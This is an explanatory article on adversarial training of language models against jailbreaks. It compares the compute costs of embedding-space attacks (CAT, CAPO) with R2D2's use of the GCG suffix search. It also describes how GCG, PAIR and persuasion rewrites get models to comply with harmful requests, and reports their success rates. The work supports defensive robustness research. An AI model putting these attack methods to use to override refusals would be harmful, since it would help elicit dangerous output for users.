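# Compute cost and inner-attack strength in continuous adversarial training of language models

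## The attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training is meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. Developers attack the model by altering its inputs until it fails on them, then update its weights so that it handles the altered inputs correctly. They repeat this throughout training, so that each attack targets the latest version of the model. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can turn a correct label into a wrong one. For large language models, the main concern is usually jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with harmful requests it should refuse.

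Adversarial training takes a lot of compute because it runs an attack before every weight update, and a search for attack text can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model. Some researchers therefore alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which takes far fewer runs but produces attacks that no user could type.

### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as two nested optimisation problems:

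$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[A(\theta, x, y)\big], \qquad \text{with}\quad A(\theta, x, y) = \max_{\delta\in S}\, L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Here $x$ is an input such as an image, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the distribution of such pairs. The model's weights are $\theta$. The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input, chosen from a set $S$ of allowed perturbations, such as all those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The loss $L$ is high when the model's output is wrong, and $A$ is the highest loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the allowed $\delta$ that gives the current model the highest loss. The outer minimisation is training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that $\delta$.

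If the loss is small at the inner maximum, it is small for every allowed perturbation, so the formulation guarantees that none of them fools the model. But the loss surface of a neural network has many local maxima, so practical attacks only approximate the inner problem. The approximation that needs the least computation, the Fast Gradient Sign Method, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input once and moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Training then replaces each input with its attacked version and updates the weights as usual.

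### A K-step attack on embeddings

A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into an embedding, a vector of real numbers. An attacker with access to the model's internals can shift these vectors slightly, which is impossible with the text itself because there is no way to add 0.01 to a word. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) bases its training methods on such shifts. For a prompt of $n$ tokens with embeddings $E(v_1),\dots,E(v_n)$, the attack feeds the model $E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n$. Each $\delta_i$ must stay within its own ball of radius $\varepsilon$, so the attack can change every embedding in the prompt, but each only slightly.

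One training iteration goes as follows.

1. Take a harmful request $x$, a safe answer $y$ and a harmful answer $\hat{y}$. In these experiments the safe answer was always "Sorry, I can't do that".
2. Look up the embeddings of $x$ and set a starting perturbation $\delta^0$, for example zero.
3. Run the model forward to get the probability of $\hat{y}$, then backward to get the gradient of its logarithm with respect to each $\delta_i$. Move each $\delta_i$ in the direction that makes $\hat{y}$ more likely.
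4. If a $\delta_i$ has left its ball, pull it back to the surface.
5. Repeat the previous two steps until there have been $K$ of them.
6. Hold $\delta^K$ fixed, compute the training loss on the perturbed prompt, and update the weights.

Steps 3 and 4 together are one attack step:

$$\delta_i^{k+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\!\left(\delta_i^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\nabla_{\delta_i}\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{k})\right)\right)$$

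where $f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the harmful answer given the perturbed embeddings. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so each coordinate moves up or down by exactly $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the one from PGD; Xhonneux and colleagues define the ball but leave the projection out of their printed update. With the Euclidean norm, which they use, it leaves a vector alone if its length is at most $\varepsilon$ and otherwise multiplies it by $\varepsilon/\lVert\delta_i\rVert_2$. A vector of length 0.08 and a radius of 0.05 give a factor of 0.625.

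The loss in step 6 has two parts. A "toward" loss raises the probability of the safe answer on the perturbed prompt, and an "away" loss lowers the probability of the harmful one. A model trained on these alone could satisfy both by refusing everything. CAT, the paper's main algorithm, therefore mixes in seven ordinary conversations for each harmful request and trains the model to keep answering them. It also puts cut-offs on the toward and away losses, because models with a very high away loss tended to stop answering harmless requests. The variant CAPO needs no ordinary conversations because its preference loss compares the model with a frozen copy of the original, which discourages large departures from it.

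All the main experiments used $K=10$. Xhonneux and colleagues scale the radius $\varepsilon$ to the average size of each model's token embeddings. The radius is less certain for Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the two smallest models they trained, because it is 0.1 in the main text but 0.3 in the table of CAT settings. For the larger models, both list 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr.

### Why the attack has a target

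The inner attack on a language model maximises the probability of a specific harmful answer. The usual attack on an image classifier is untargeted. It raises the loss on the correct label, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attack. This method works badly on a chatbot because an attack that only made "Sorry, I can't do that" less likely could produce a differently worded refusal or gibberish, neither of which is harmful.

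In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) target an opening such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. They don't specify a whole harmful answer because many different answers would do, and they expected that a model which has begun to comply will usually continue. They include the restatement because the attack could otherwise make the model say "Sure" by overriding the question, for instance with an instruction to tell a joke.

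Choosing a target also makes training follow the min-max formula less closely. CAT uses the perturbation that makes $\hat{y}$ most likely. This is the worst case for the away loss, but not necessarily for the toward loss, whose worst case is the perturbation that makes the safe answer least likely. Xhonneux and colleagues considered computing a separate attack for each loss but left this for later work because of the extra compute.

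There is also a larger mismatch between the bounded perturbations used in training and the unrestricted text of jailbreaks. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan et al., 2024), a benchmark of harmful requests and automated attacks, distinguishes adversarial perturbations, which are bounded and preserve an input's meaning, from automated red teaming, which allows any input. Jailbreaks belong to the second category. Continuous adversarial training takes the bounded ball from the first, in the hope that resistance inside it carries over to prompts far outside it. No theorem in the min-max framework guarantees this, so the evidence has to come from experiments with real text.

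### One step of a discrete attack

The standard source of such text is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou and colleagues introduced. GCG leaves the user's request intact and appends a suffix, 20 tokens long in their experiments, which it improves one token at a time. Each step has four parts.

- *Gradient.* One forward and one backward pass give an estimate, for every position in the suffix and every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there. The loss is the negative log-probability of the target opening.
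- *Candidate swaps.* For each position GCG keeps the 256 most promising tokens, which over 20 positions makes 5,120 possible swaps. It draws 512 candidates at random from these.
- *Testing.* Each candidate is a complete suffix that differs from the current one in a single token. GCG runs the model on every one of them and records the actual loss.
- *Selection.* The candidate with the lowest loss becomes the new suffix.

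GCG uses most of its compute to test candidate token swaps, and the gradient cannot replace these tests. The gradient describes the effect of a very small change, while a swap jumps from one token's embedding to another's, with no allowed points in between. A swap that looks good to first order can easily turn out to be useless, so GCG uses the gradient only to narrow the candidates and then tests those that remain. An embedding attack doesn't need these tests because it is allowed to make small moves along the gradient. It needs one forward and one backward pass per step, while GCG with these settings needs 513 forward passes and one backward pass.

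Zou and colleagues ran 500 such steps, or roughly 256,000 forward passes for a single suffix. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, likewise say that discrete attacks typically take more than 100,000 model calls. Their own faster attack is also called PGD, but it is a discrete attack, unlike the embedding attack in CAT. It lets each token become a weighted mixture of vocabulary items during the search, then converts the mixture back into real tokens and keeps the best real prompt it has found.

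### How R2D2 fits GCG into training

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG takes 20 minutes to produce one test case against a model with 7 billion parameters on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that rate, running eight new attacks for each of 500 weight updates would occupy one processor for about 55 days. Their training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), avoids most of this computation by starting attacks from scratch only when necessary. They took this idea from work on fast adversarial training for image classifiers.

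R2D2 keeps a pool of 180 test cases, each with an attack prompt and the harmful text it should elicit. At each iteration it draws 8 of them at random and improves each prompt with 5 GCG steps against the current model. It again computes a toward loss and an away loss on the results, and adds an ordinary fine-tuning loss on a conversation dataset to preserve usefulness. After the weight update, the improved prompts go back into the pool, where later iterations can improve them further. Every 50 updates, the method resets 20 percent of the pool so that the attacks do not all become similar.

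The pool spreads one long optimisation over many weight updates. Over 500 iterations, an average slot comes up about 22 times and receives about 111 GCG steps, which resets divide among several attacks. Each attack therefore gets far fewer than the 500 steps of a full GCG run, and because the model changes between visits, some of the earlier progress may not carry over. R2D2 thus also trains on a weakened version of its attack.

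The figures above come from the HarmBench paper. Xhonneux and colleagues, who cite the project's code repository for the batch size, assume 32 attacked prompts per iteration and 2,000 iterations. Their total is sixteen times the HarmBench paper's, so any comparison of training compute depends on which description is right.

### What "attack strength" can mean

Researchers in adversarial training often call an inner attack weak or strong without saying in which respect. The most visible measure is the number of steps $K$, which is easy to report and determines how much compute the attack uses, since each step of an embedding attack adds a forward and a backward pass.

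The radius $\varepsilon$ is part of the problem that the attack tries to solve, and changing it adds no compute. A larger ball contains every perturbation that a smaller one does, so its worst case is at least as bad. Training with a large $\varepsilon$ is therefore harder for the model, even if the attack takes a single step.

Then there is the question of how close the attack comes to the worst case within the radius it has. For the embedding attack this is the gap

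$$\max_{\delta}\,\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)\;-\;\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta^{K})$$

with the maximum over all perturbations inside the ball. The min-max formula cares about this quantity, and nobody can compute it directly, because nobody knows the true maximum. The available evidence is indirect. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from many random points around the same image, in datasets of handwritten digits and small photographs. The loss levelled off after a small number of steps. For five images from each dataset they used 100,000 starting points, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They took this as a sign that PGD comes about as close as any gradient-based attack can, while allowing that isolated higher maxima might exist. Their tests concerned image classifiers, and they do not settle how quickly an attack on a language model's embeddings levels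 off.

More steps do not necessarily narrow the gap. A hundred steps with a tiny $\alpha$ may never reach the edge of the ball, while a single step as long as the radius will, though perhaps in a poor direction if the loss surface curves. In a very small ball the surface is nearly flat, so one step may be close to the best available. An experiment that changes $K$ along with $\alpha$ or $\varepsilon$ does not isolate the effect of the number of steps.

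The first of three questions about continuous adversarial training is how much compute it saves. Xhonneux and colleagues claim a factor of at least 299 over R2D2, but the answer depends on both the settings and the unit of measurement. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolbox for robustness research, tracks an attack's budget separately in queries, time and FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs).

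Another question is how many attack steps training needs. If one step were as effective as ten, the inner attack would use a tenth of the compute.

The last question is whether a weak inner attack makes training look more successful than it is. A low loss on attacked prompts can mean that the model resists every perturbation in the ball, or only that the attack failed to find the ones that work. Image classifiers trained on single-step attacks sometimes suddenly lose their resistance to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. Even training with a compute-intensive inner attack may not protect equally well against other kinds of attack. Mazeika and colleagues found that R2D2 helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language model writes the jailbreak.

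## Counting model passes

The claim that continuous adversarial training needs at least 299 times less compute than R2D2 is based on a count of model passes. Xhonneux and colleagues count each forward or backward run of the model on one input as one pass, and calculate the number of passes from each algorithm's settings. Redoing the calculation with the formulas in their appendix gives the published results. But the figure of 299 is for CAPO, not CAT, and it falls to about 19 if R2D2 trained only as long as its own paper reports.

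### Passes per attack

R2D2 runs five GCG steps on each attacked prompt before a weight update, at 513 forward passes and one backward pass per step. CAT and CAPO run ten embedding steps, at one pass each way. For a single prompt the totals are

$$5\times 513+5=2{,}570 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10+10=20,$$

which gives a ratio of 128.5. Step for step the gap is twice as wide, 514 passes against 2, but the embedding attack takes twice as many steps.

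Nearly all of R2D2's passes are used to test candidates, so the ratio depends on how many candidates GCG tries. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much compute it takes to jailbreak a model, ran GCG with 128 candidates per step instead of 512. With that setting, R2D2's five steps would take 650 passes, and the ratio would drop to 32.5. However, R2D2 might train a less robust model with so few candidates.

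A complete GCG attack takes far more than 2,570 passes. Xhonneux and colleagues at one point give 2,570 as the figure for GCG "with default settings", but their introduction puts a single attack at hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. The higher figure is correct for a full GCG run, which takes 257,000 passes, 12,850 times as many as the embedding attack. R2D2 cuts this to 2,570 per weight update by reusing prompts from a pool, whereas the embedding attack starts afresh every time. The factor of 128.5 is therefore the embedding attack's saving over R2D2, which already needs only a hundredth of the passes of a full GCG run.

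### Passes per training run

A whole run also includes the weight updates themselves. Let $T$ be the number of updates, $b_{adv}$ the number of attacked prompts in each, and $b_{ut}$ the number of ordinary conversations. Let $K$ be the number of attack steps and $c$ the passes in one step, which is 514 for GCG and 2 for the embedding attack. The formulas of Xhonneux and colleagues then reduce to one:

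$$P = T\,\big[\,2\,(b_{ut}+2b_{adv}) + c\,K\,b_{adv}\,\big]$$

The first term inside the brackets covers the weight update. An ordinary conversation needs one forward and one backward pass. An attacked prompt needs two of each, because the model processes it once with the safe answer for the toward loss and once with the harmful answer for the away loss. The second term covers the attacks.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
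|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| Attacked prompts per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Ordinary conversations per update | 224 | 54 | 0 |
| Passes per attacked prompt, attack | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes per attacked prompt, weight update | 18 | 17.5 | 4 |
| Attacked prompts in the whole run | 64,000 | 6,240 | 23,040 |
| Passes in the whole run | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |

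The weight-update row includes the model passes on ordinary conversations, divided among the attacked prompts. A prompt counts once for each time training uses it.

R2D2's total is 299.5 times CAPO's and about 708 times CAT's, so "at least 299" is a fair summary because it uses the smaller ratio. The figure is easy to misread, though, because Xhonneux and colleagues' description of CAT gives 299 as the advantage of the continuous attack itself. By their own count, that advantage is 128.5.

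The 299-fold difference in total passes is the product of two factors. Including its share of the weight update, an attacked prompt takes 2,588 passes in R2D2 and 24 in CAPO, a ratio of about 108. R2D2 also trains on 64,000 attacked prompts to CAPO's 23,040, a ratio of about 2.8. Only the factor of 108 comes from replacing GCG with an attack that needs fewer passes. The rest comes from a shorter training schedule, which a developer could also use with R2D2, at an unknown loss of robustness.

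For CAT the schedule matters even more. Its ordinary conversations bring the cost of an attacked prompt to 37.5 passes, so the saving per prompt is only 69-fold. The remaining factor of about 10 arises because CAT trains on 6,240 attacked prompts. CAT thus has the larger total saving of the two variants and the smaller saving per prompt. (The appendix uses 54 ordinary conversations per batch, although a batch of 64 with seven conversations for every harmful request would contain 56. The correction changes 708 to about 699.)

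### How far the ratio depends on its assumptions

The assumption with the largest effect is the length of R2D2's training. The shorter schedule that Mazeika and colleagues report has 4,000 attacked prompts instead of 64,000. If the proportion of ordinary conversations stays the same, R2D2 then needs 10,352,000 passes, about 19 times CAPO's total and 44 times CAT's. On this schedule R2D2 trains on fewer attacked prompts than either continuous method, which offsets part of the continuous methods' saving per attack. The per-attack ratio is 128.5 on either schedule.

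Backward passes are the next problem, since the count gives them the same weight as forward passes. The usual estimate for this kind of model, which Ehghaghi and colleagues also use, puts a forward pass at about

$$C_{\text{fwd}}\approx 2NL$$

A forward pass is usually estimated at $2NL$ FLOPs, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $L$ the number of tokens, and a backward pass at twice that. Counting each backward pass as two units raises R2D2's attack only from 2,570 to 2,575 units, but it raises the embedding attack from 20 to 30, because half of its passes are backward. The ratio per attack falls from 128.5 to about 86, and the reduction in compute for the whole run falls to a factor of about 201 for CAPO and 474 for CAT.

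Ehghaghi and colleagues checked how much this weighting matters for GCG. They write the cost of one GCG step as

$$(128+\beta)\cdot 2NL_{\text{opt}} + \text{the cost of generating and judging a response},$$

where $L_{\text{opt}}$ is the length of the prompt with its suffix and $\beta$ is the price of the backward pass in forward passes. They set $\beta$ to 3, which is the usual 2 plus half as much again for the work of ranking token swaps. Varying it between 2 and 4 changed the cost of a step by about 1 percent for large models and 5 percent for a model with half a billion parameters. By the formula itself, a change of 1 in $\beta$ shifts the cost by less than 1 percent at any model size, so the figure for the small model doesn't follow from it. Either way GCG's cost is insensitive to the weighting. The uncertainty in the ratio comes almost entirely from the embedding attack.

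A weight of 2 may be too high for that attack. A backward pass computes gradients with respect to each layer's inputs and its weights, and each of these two sets takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. An attack on the embeddings needs only the input gradients. If the training code skips the weight gradients, a backward pass inside the attack takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, and the equal weighting is roughly right. Xhonneux and colleagues also train with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them, so even the weight update needs few weight gradients. The saving per attack is probably between 86 and 128.5, depending on the implementation.

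The count for CAPO also omits the passes through the frozen copy of the original model that its preference loss needs. Each attacked prompt needs two of these forward passes, one for each answer. Including them raises CAPO's count from 24 to 26 passes per prompt and lowers the ratio of R2D2's passes to CAPO's from about 300 to 277. Xhonneux and colleagues run the frozen model on the original prompt without the perturbation, because attacking its input as well made training unstable in a related setup. Its outputs for a given prompt therefore never change. Computing them once and storing them would cut these extra passes by a factor of 20, because CAPO goes through its data 20 times.

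| Assumption | Saving of CAPO over R2D2 | Saving of CAT over R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| As Xhonneux and colleagues count | 300 | 708 |
| Frozen model's passes included | 277 | 708 |
| Backward passes count double | 201 | 474 |
| R2D2 schedule from Mazeika and colleagues | 19 | 44 |
| That schedule, with backward passes double | 13 | 30 |

Continuous adversarial training needs fewer passes under every one of these assumptions, but the size of the saving varies more than twentyfold.

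### How much fewer attack steps would save

Ten attack steps sound like ten times the work of one, and Xhonneux and colleagues write that they increase training time "by an order of magnitude". Their own formula gives a smaller increase. For an embedding attack $c=2$, and dividing the passes of a run with $K$ attack steps by those of a run with no attack gives the overhead:

$$\frac{b_{ut}+2b_{adv}+K\,b_{adv}}{b_{ut}+2b_{adv}}$$

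The number of weight updates cancels, and so does the compute counted for each backward pass, as long as it is the same in the attack and in the update.

| Attack steps $K$ | Overhead for CAT | Overhead for CAPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 1.23 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 1.57 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 2.14 | 6.00 |

With ten attack steps, CAT uses a little more than twice as much compute as the same fine-tuning without attacks, and CAPO uses six times as much. In the standard method for image classifiers, ten steps raise compute elevenfold, because the weight update needs only one forward and one backward pass per image. The increase is smaller for CAPO because its two losses double the compute needed for the update, so the attack makes up a smaller share of the total. It is smaller still for CAT, which also trains on almost seven ordinary conversations per attacked prompt and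 runs no attack on them.

Cutting $K$ from 10 to 1 therefore reduces the number of passes by far less than a factor of ten. CAT's passes per update fall from 300 to 156, a factor of 1.9. CAPO's fall from 1,536 to 384, a factor of 4, or 3.25 if the frozen model runs again for every prompt. Even if the attack required no passes, CAT's total would fall by a factor of only 2.14 from its ten-step level. These limits don't depend on whether one step trains a comparably robust model, which has to be tested by experiment.

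R2D2 is different because GCG accounts for 99.3 percent of its passes, while the attack makes up 83 percent in CAPO and 53 percent in CAT. Reducing R2D2's five GCG steps to one would cut its total passes by a factor of 4.9. Switching to embedding attacks already removes most of the attack passes that a developer could save, so reducing the steps further matters much less, especially in a run with plenty of ordinary data. The per-attack ratio is misleading here because it rises tenfold with $K=1$, from 128.5 to 1,285, while CAT's saving over R2D2 for the whole run less than doubles.

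### What a pass count leaves out

Passes differ in length, and by the estimate of $2NL$, a pass over 256 tokens takes more than twice as much compute as one over 100. Xhonneux and colleagues cut sequences off at 256 tokens for CAT and 128 for CAPO, and the ordinary conversations are likely to be much longer than a one-sentence harmful request with its answer. In the experiments of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the harmful prompt and the GCG suffix together averaged about 80 to 120 tokens. If, for illustration, each of CAT's ordinary conversations fills 256 tokens and every pass on an attacked prompt covers 100, ten attack steps increase training compute by about 50 percent, rather than the 114 percent obtained by counting passes. Cutting the ten steps to one then reduces training compute by a factor of 1.4 instead of 1.9.

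Passes also differ in how well they run in parallel. GCG's 512 candidates don't depend on each other, so a processor can test many of them at once. The ten steps of an embedding attack must run in order because each starts from the perturbation produced by the last. On hardware large enough to test all 512 candidates together, five GCG steps would take 15 passes in sequence (a forward pass, a backward pass and one batch of tests per step), while the embedding attack would take 20. No real training run with many prompts per batch gets near this limit, but 128.5 times as many passes need not take 128.5 times as long. GCG's candidates also share the text of the user's request, so code can store the model's intermediate results for that text instead of recomputing them 512 times.

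One step of an embedding attack on a batch of prompts can, however, take more memory than the same number of candidate tests, which limits how many prompts fit on a processor. The step includes a backward pass, so the processor has to hold the intermediate results of the forward pass until the backward pass uses them. Candidate tests need no gradients, so the processor can discard those results at once. Xhonneux and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing the model's weights in 4 bits each during training, which leaves the number of passes unchanged.

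The count also doesn't adjust for differences between the models. R2D2 trained a model with 7 billion parameters, while the settings that Xhonneux and colleagues list for CAPO are for models with 2 and 3.8 billion, on which a pass takes less compute. Mazeika and colleagues also started from a base version of Mistral, which couldn't yet hold a conversation, so R2D2's training had to teach it to chat as well as to refuse. CAT and CAPO start from models that can already chat. By Xhonneux and colleagues' count, R2D2's ordinary conversations take 896,000 passes, more than the whole CAPO run. That is only half a percent of R2D2's total, but the need to teach conversation may also have lengthened the training and so increased the number of GCG attacks.

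Finally, the ratios of model passes are harder to interpret because the two methods produced different results. On 40 harmful requests, GCG never succeeded against the R2D2 model and succeeded in 5 percent of cases against a Zephyr model trained on embedding attacks. (The results table labels this model CAPO, but the list of settings has it under CAT.) PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the jailbreak, succeeded in 60 percent of cases against R2D2 and 10 percent against the other model, although the running text gives 40 percent for R2D2. The R2D2 model scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, at 61.7 against 56.7, but it answered only 42.5 percent of harmless requests, while the other model answered nearly all of them. Results also varied among models given continuous adversarial training, and PAIR still succeeded in 77.5 percent of cases against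 Mistral after CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues did not measure how many passes each method needs to reach a given level of robustness, so the ratios of 299 and 708 compare particular training runs with different outcomes.

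## Measured compute and running time

Estimates of how much compute continuous adversarial training saves vary more when researchers measure time or FLOPs than when they count model passes. R2D2 takes from about 10 to more than 1,000 times as much GPU time as continuous adversarial training. The largest figures come from timing a single weight update and multiplying by the number of updates, while complete training runs give a factor of about 10. In FLOPs, the factor for classifiers built from language models is between 4 and 20.

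### One weight update on one A100

Xhonneux and colleagues timed one weight update of each method on a single A100 with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. R2D2 took 1,567.8 seconds (about 26 minutes), while CAT and CAPO took 3.2 seconds each. The other rows of this table follow from those timings and the settings listed in the paper.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per weight update | 1,567.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
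| Weight updates | 2,000 | 780 | 360 |
| GPU-hours for the whole run | 871 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Attacked prompts per update | 32 | 8 | 64 |
| Seconds per attacked prompt | 49 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Milliseconds per model pass | 18.9 | 10.7 | 2.1 |

A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one processor, so on a single A100, R2D2 would take 36 days, CAT 42 minutes, and CAPO 19 minutes. R2D2 would take about 1,256 times as long as CAT and 2,722 times as long as CAPO. The corresponding ratios of pass counts are much lower, at 708 and 299.

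R2D2 takes 490 times as long per update as CAT, partly because it attacks four times as many prompts per update. Per attacked prompt, it takes about 122 times as long but uses only 69 times as many passes, so each R2D2 pass takes nearly twice as long as a CAT pass. This is surprising, because GCG can test its candidates in large parallel batches. Slow attack code, or too little memory for large batches on a single card, could explain the slower passes.

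CAPO's timing is harder to accept, because CAPO and CAT both took 3.2 seconds even though the listed settings give CAPO 1,536 passes per update and CAT 300. CAPO's sequences are shorter, but if a conversation has 256 tokens and an attacked prompt has 100, CAPO still processes more than three times as many tokens per update as CAT. One of the two timings was probably measured with a different batch, so the ratio of 2,722 deserves little weight.

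### Complete training runs

In *MIXAT*, Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025) list the hardware and time for complete training runs. They measured most of these themselves on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and took the R2D2 figures from Mazeika and colleagues.

| Method | Processors | Time | Weight updates | GPU-hours | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 8 A100 | 16 h | 2,000 | 128 | $192.0 |
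| CAT | 2 A100 | 6 h 40 min | 760 | 13.3 | $20.0 |
| PAP-AT | 2 A100 | 2 h 50 min | 300 | 5.7 | $8.9 |
| MixAT | 2 A100 | 4 h | 300 | 8.0 | $11.2 |
| MixAT | 1 H200 | 2 h 5 min | 300 | 2.1 | $10.6 |
| MixAT with GCG | 1 H200 | 16 h | 300 | 16.0 | $80.2 |

The 128 GPU-hours reported for R2D2 is about a seventh of the 871 implied by the single-update timing. Mazeika and colleagues' figure of 20 minutes for one GCG attack helps show where the gap comes from. If that attack ran for the usual 500 steps, each step took 2.4 seconds. R2D2's update as Xhonneux and colleagues describe it, with five steps on each of 32 prompts, should then require 384 seconds of GCG, about a quarter of the time they measured for an update. Over 2,000 updates, GCG would take 213 GPU-hours with 32 attacked prompts per update, or 53 with the 8 that the HarmBench paper describes. The reported 128 lies between these estimates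 and also includes the weight updates.

Slower attack code and an overstated batch size could explain the gap, but this is an inference from arithmetic. The length of the R2D2 run is also uncertain, because Dékány and colleagues list 2,000 updates and the HarmBench paper gives 500.

The figures for CAT disagree even more. Dékány and colleagues needed 13.3 GPU-hours for almost the same number of updates, 19 times the 0.69 implied by Xhonneux and colleagues' timing of 3.2 seconds. Dékány and colleagues' training took 47 gigabytes of memory, more than one of their 40-gigabyte A100s holds, so the second card may have added memory but not speed. That would explain a factor of two at most. The rest is unexplained, although the 3.2 seconds could cover only part of a batch that the GPU had to process in several pieces.

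With both corrections, R2D2 takes 9.6 times as many GPU-hours as CAT instead of 1,256 times. The lower ratio is more credible because it comes from complete runs, but two groups ran them with different code and numbers of updates.

### Adding one attack at a time

MixAT, a training method from Dékány and colleagues, allows cleaner comparisons. About half of its training batches use harmful requests that a second language model has rewritten with persuasion techniques (an attack called PAP), and the rest use the plain requests. It then runs CAT's embedding attack on both kinds. PAP-AT trains on the rewrites without an embedding attack. A third variant replaces 10 percent of MixAT's attacked prompts with prompts attacked with 100 steps of GCG.

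On one H200 with 300 updates, adding GCG to that tenth of the prompts lengthened training from 2 hours 5 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 7.7. The factor was also 7.7 for Llama 3 8B, and it was 8.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. The paper's running text gives the increase as eightfold in one place and fivefold in another. Each pair of runs used the same model, processor and number of updates, so the extra time comes from the discrete GCG attack.

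If each update attacks eight prompts, as in CAT, the added time is about 2.1 seconds per GCG step. This is close to the 2.4 seconds from HarmBench, though on a newer processor, and far below the 9.8 seconds implied by Xhonneux and colleagues' measurement. The variant averages ten GCG steps per attacked prompt, twice as many as R2D2 takes between weight updates. If time grows in proportion to the number of steps, giving every prompt R2D2's five steps would make MixAT's run a little over four times as long. Estimating the same change to CAT by counting passes would give a factor of about 70. GCG's candidate tests therefore appear to run much more efficiently than ordinary training passes.

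The embedding attack adds much less. On the same processors and with 300 updates each, MixAT took 41 percent longer than PAP-AT on Zephyr, 32 percent longer on Llama 3, 20 percent longer on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 75 percent longer on the 32-billion-parameter version. Counting passes gives an estimated increase of 114 percent for CAT's ten attack steps. Adjusting for the greater length of ordinary conversations lowers the estimate to about 50 percent, which is within the measured range. The measured increases may be slightly too low, because only half of MixAT's batches contain the rewritten requests, which are longer than the originals.

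By these measurements, removing the embedding attack completely would shorten the four MixAT runs by 17 to 43 percent. Cutting the attack from ten steps to one would save somewhat less.

PAP-AT shows that a discrete attack can take little compute. Its updates took 34 seconds on two A100s, compared with 32 for CAT, and the rewrites cost less than a dollar per run. The heavy compute use comes from searching for tokens with GCG.

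### FLOPs for classifiers

In *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared R2D2 and CAT as baselines for a method that computes attacks on a pruned copy of the model. They used a simpler task, turning three language models into classifiers that label film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker appends ten tokens to a review to flip the predicted label. In their version of CAT, the inner attack raises the loss on the correct label instead of aiming for a harmful answer.

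| Model | R2D2, 10¹² FLOPs | CAT, 10¹² FLOPs | Ratio | GCG success after R2D2 | GCG success after CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,750.4 | 184.5 | 20.3 | 58% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 331.2 | 75.9 | 4.4 | 35% | 35% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 161.7 | 32.2 | 5.0 | 19% | 19% |

He and colleagues label these figures as FLOPs per step, but they normalise them to one training example of 512 tokens, not to one weight update. With $N$ parameters, $L$ tokens and $K$ attack steps, their estimate for CAT is

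$$C_{\text{CAT}}\approx(4K+8)\,NL.$$

Each attack step takes $4NL$ for one forward and one backward pass, and the remaining $8NL$ covers a weight update on the clean and attacked versions of the example. With ten steps, the total is $48NL$, equivalent to 24 forward passes. Xhonneux and colleagues count the same number per attacked prompt for CAPO.

For R2D2, He and colleagues add the cost of the whole attack search to the cost of training and divide by the number of training examples:

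$$C_{\text{R2D2}}=\frac{C_{\text{train}}+C_{\text{search}}}{D_{\text{train}}/512}$$

where $D_{\text{train}}$ is the number of tokens in all the training examples together. Training accounts for less than 3 percent of the total, so the result depends almost entirely on how much searching each training example has to pay for.

These ratios are far below 299, and most of the difference is traceable:

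- *Whole runs and single examples.* The factor of 299 is for complete runs, and per attacked prompt the ratio is only 108.
- *Fewer candidates.* He and colleagues' GCG tests 128 candidates per step instead of 512, which alone would bring the ratio of 108 down to about 28.
- *Reused attacks.* Their R2D2 works in rounds. Each round attacks 200 reviews, adds the successful attacks to a pool and then trains for 200 updates on examples drawn mostly from that pool. The search therefore averages 4.3 GCG steps per training example for Llama, 2.5 for Qwen and 1.9 for Pythia, where the original method takes 5 per attacked prompt.

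With all three changes, the published settings imply ratios of about 23, 14 and 11. The reported ratios of 20, 4.4 and 5.0 are lower still, especially for the two smaller models. He and colleagues give no token count for the search, and reviews shorter than 512 tokens could explain part of the remaining gap. Switching from passes to FLOPs makes little difference, because they count the same number of FLOPs for a forward pass as for a backward pass inside the attack.

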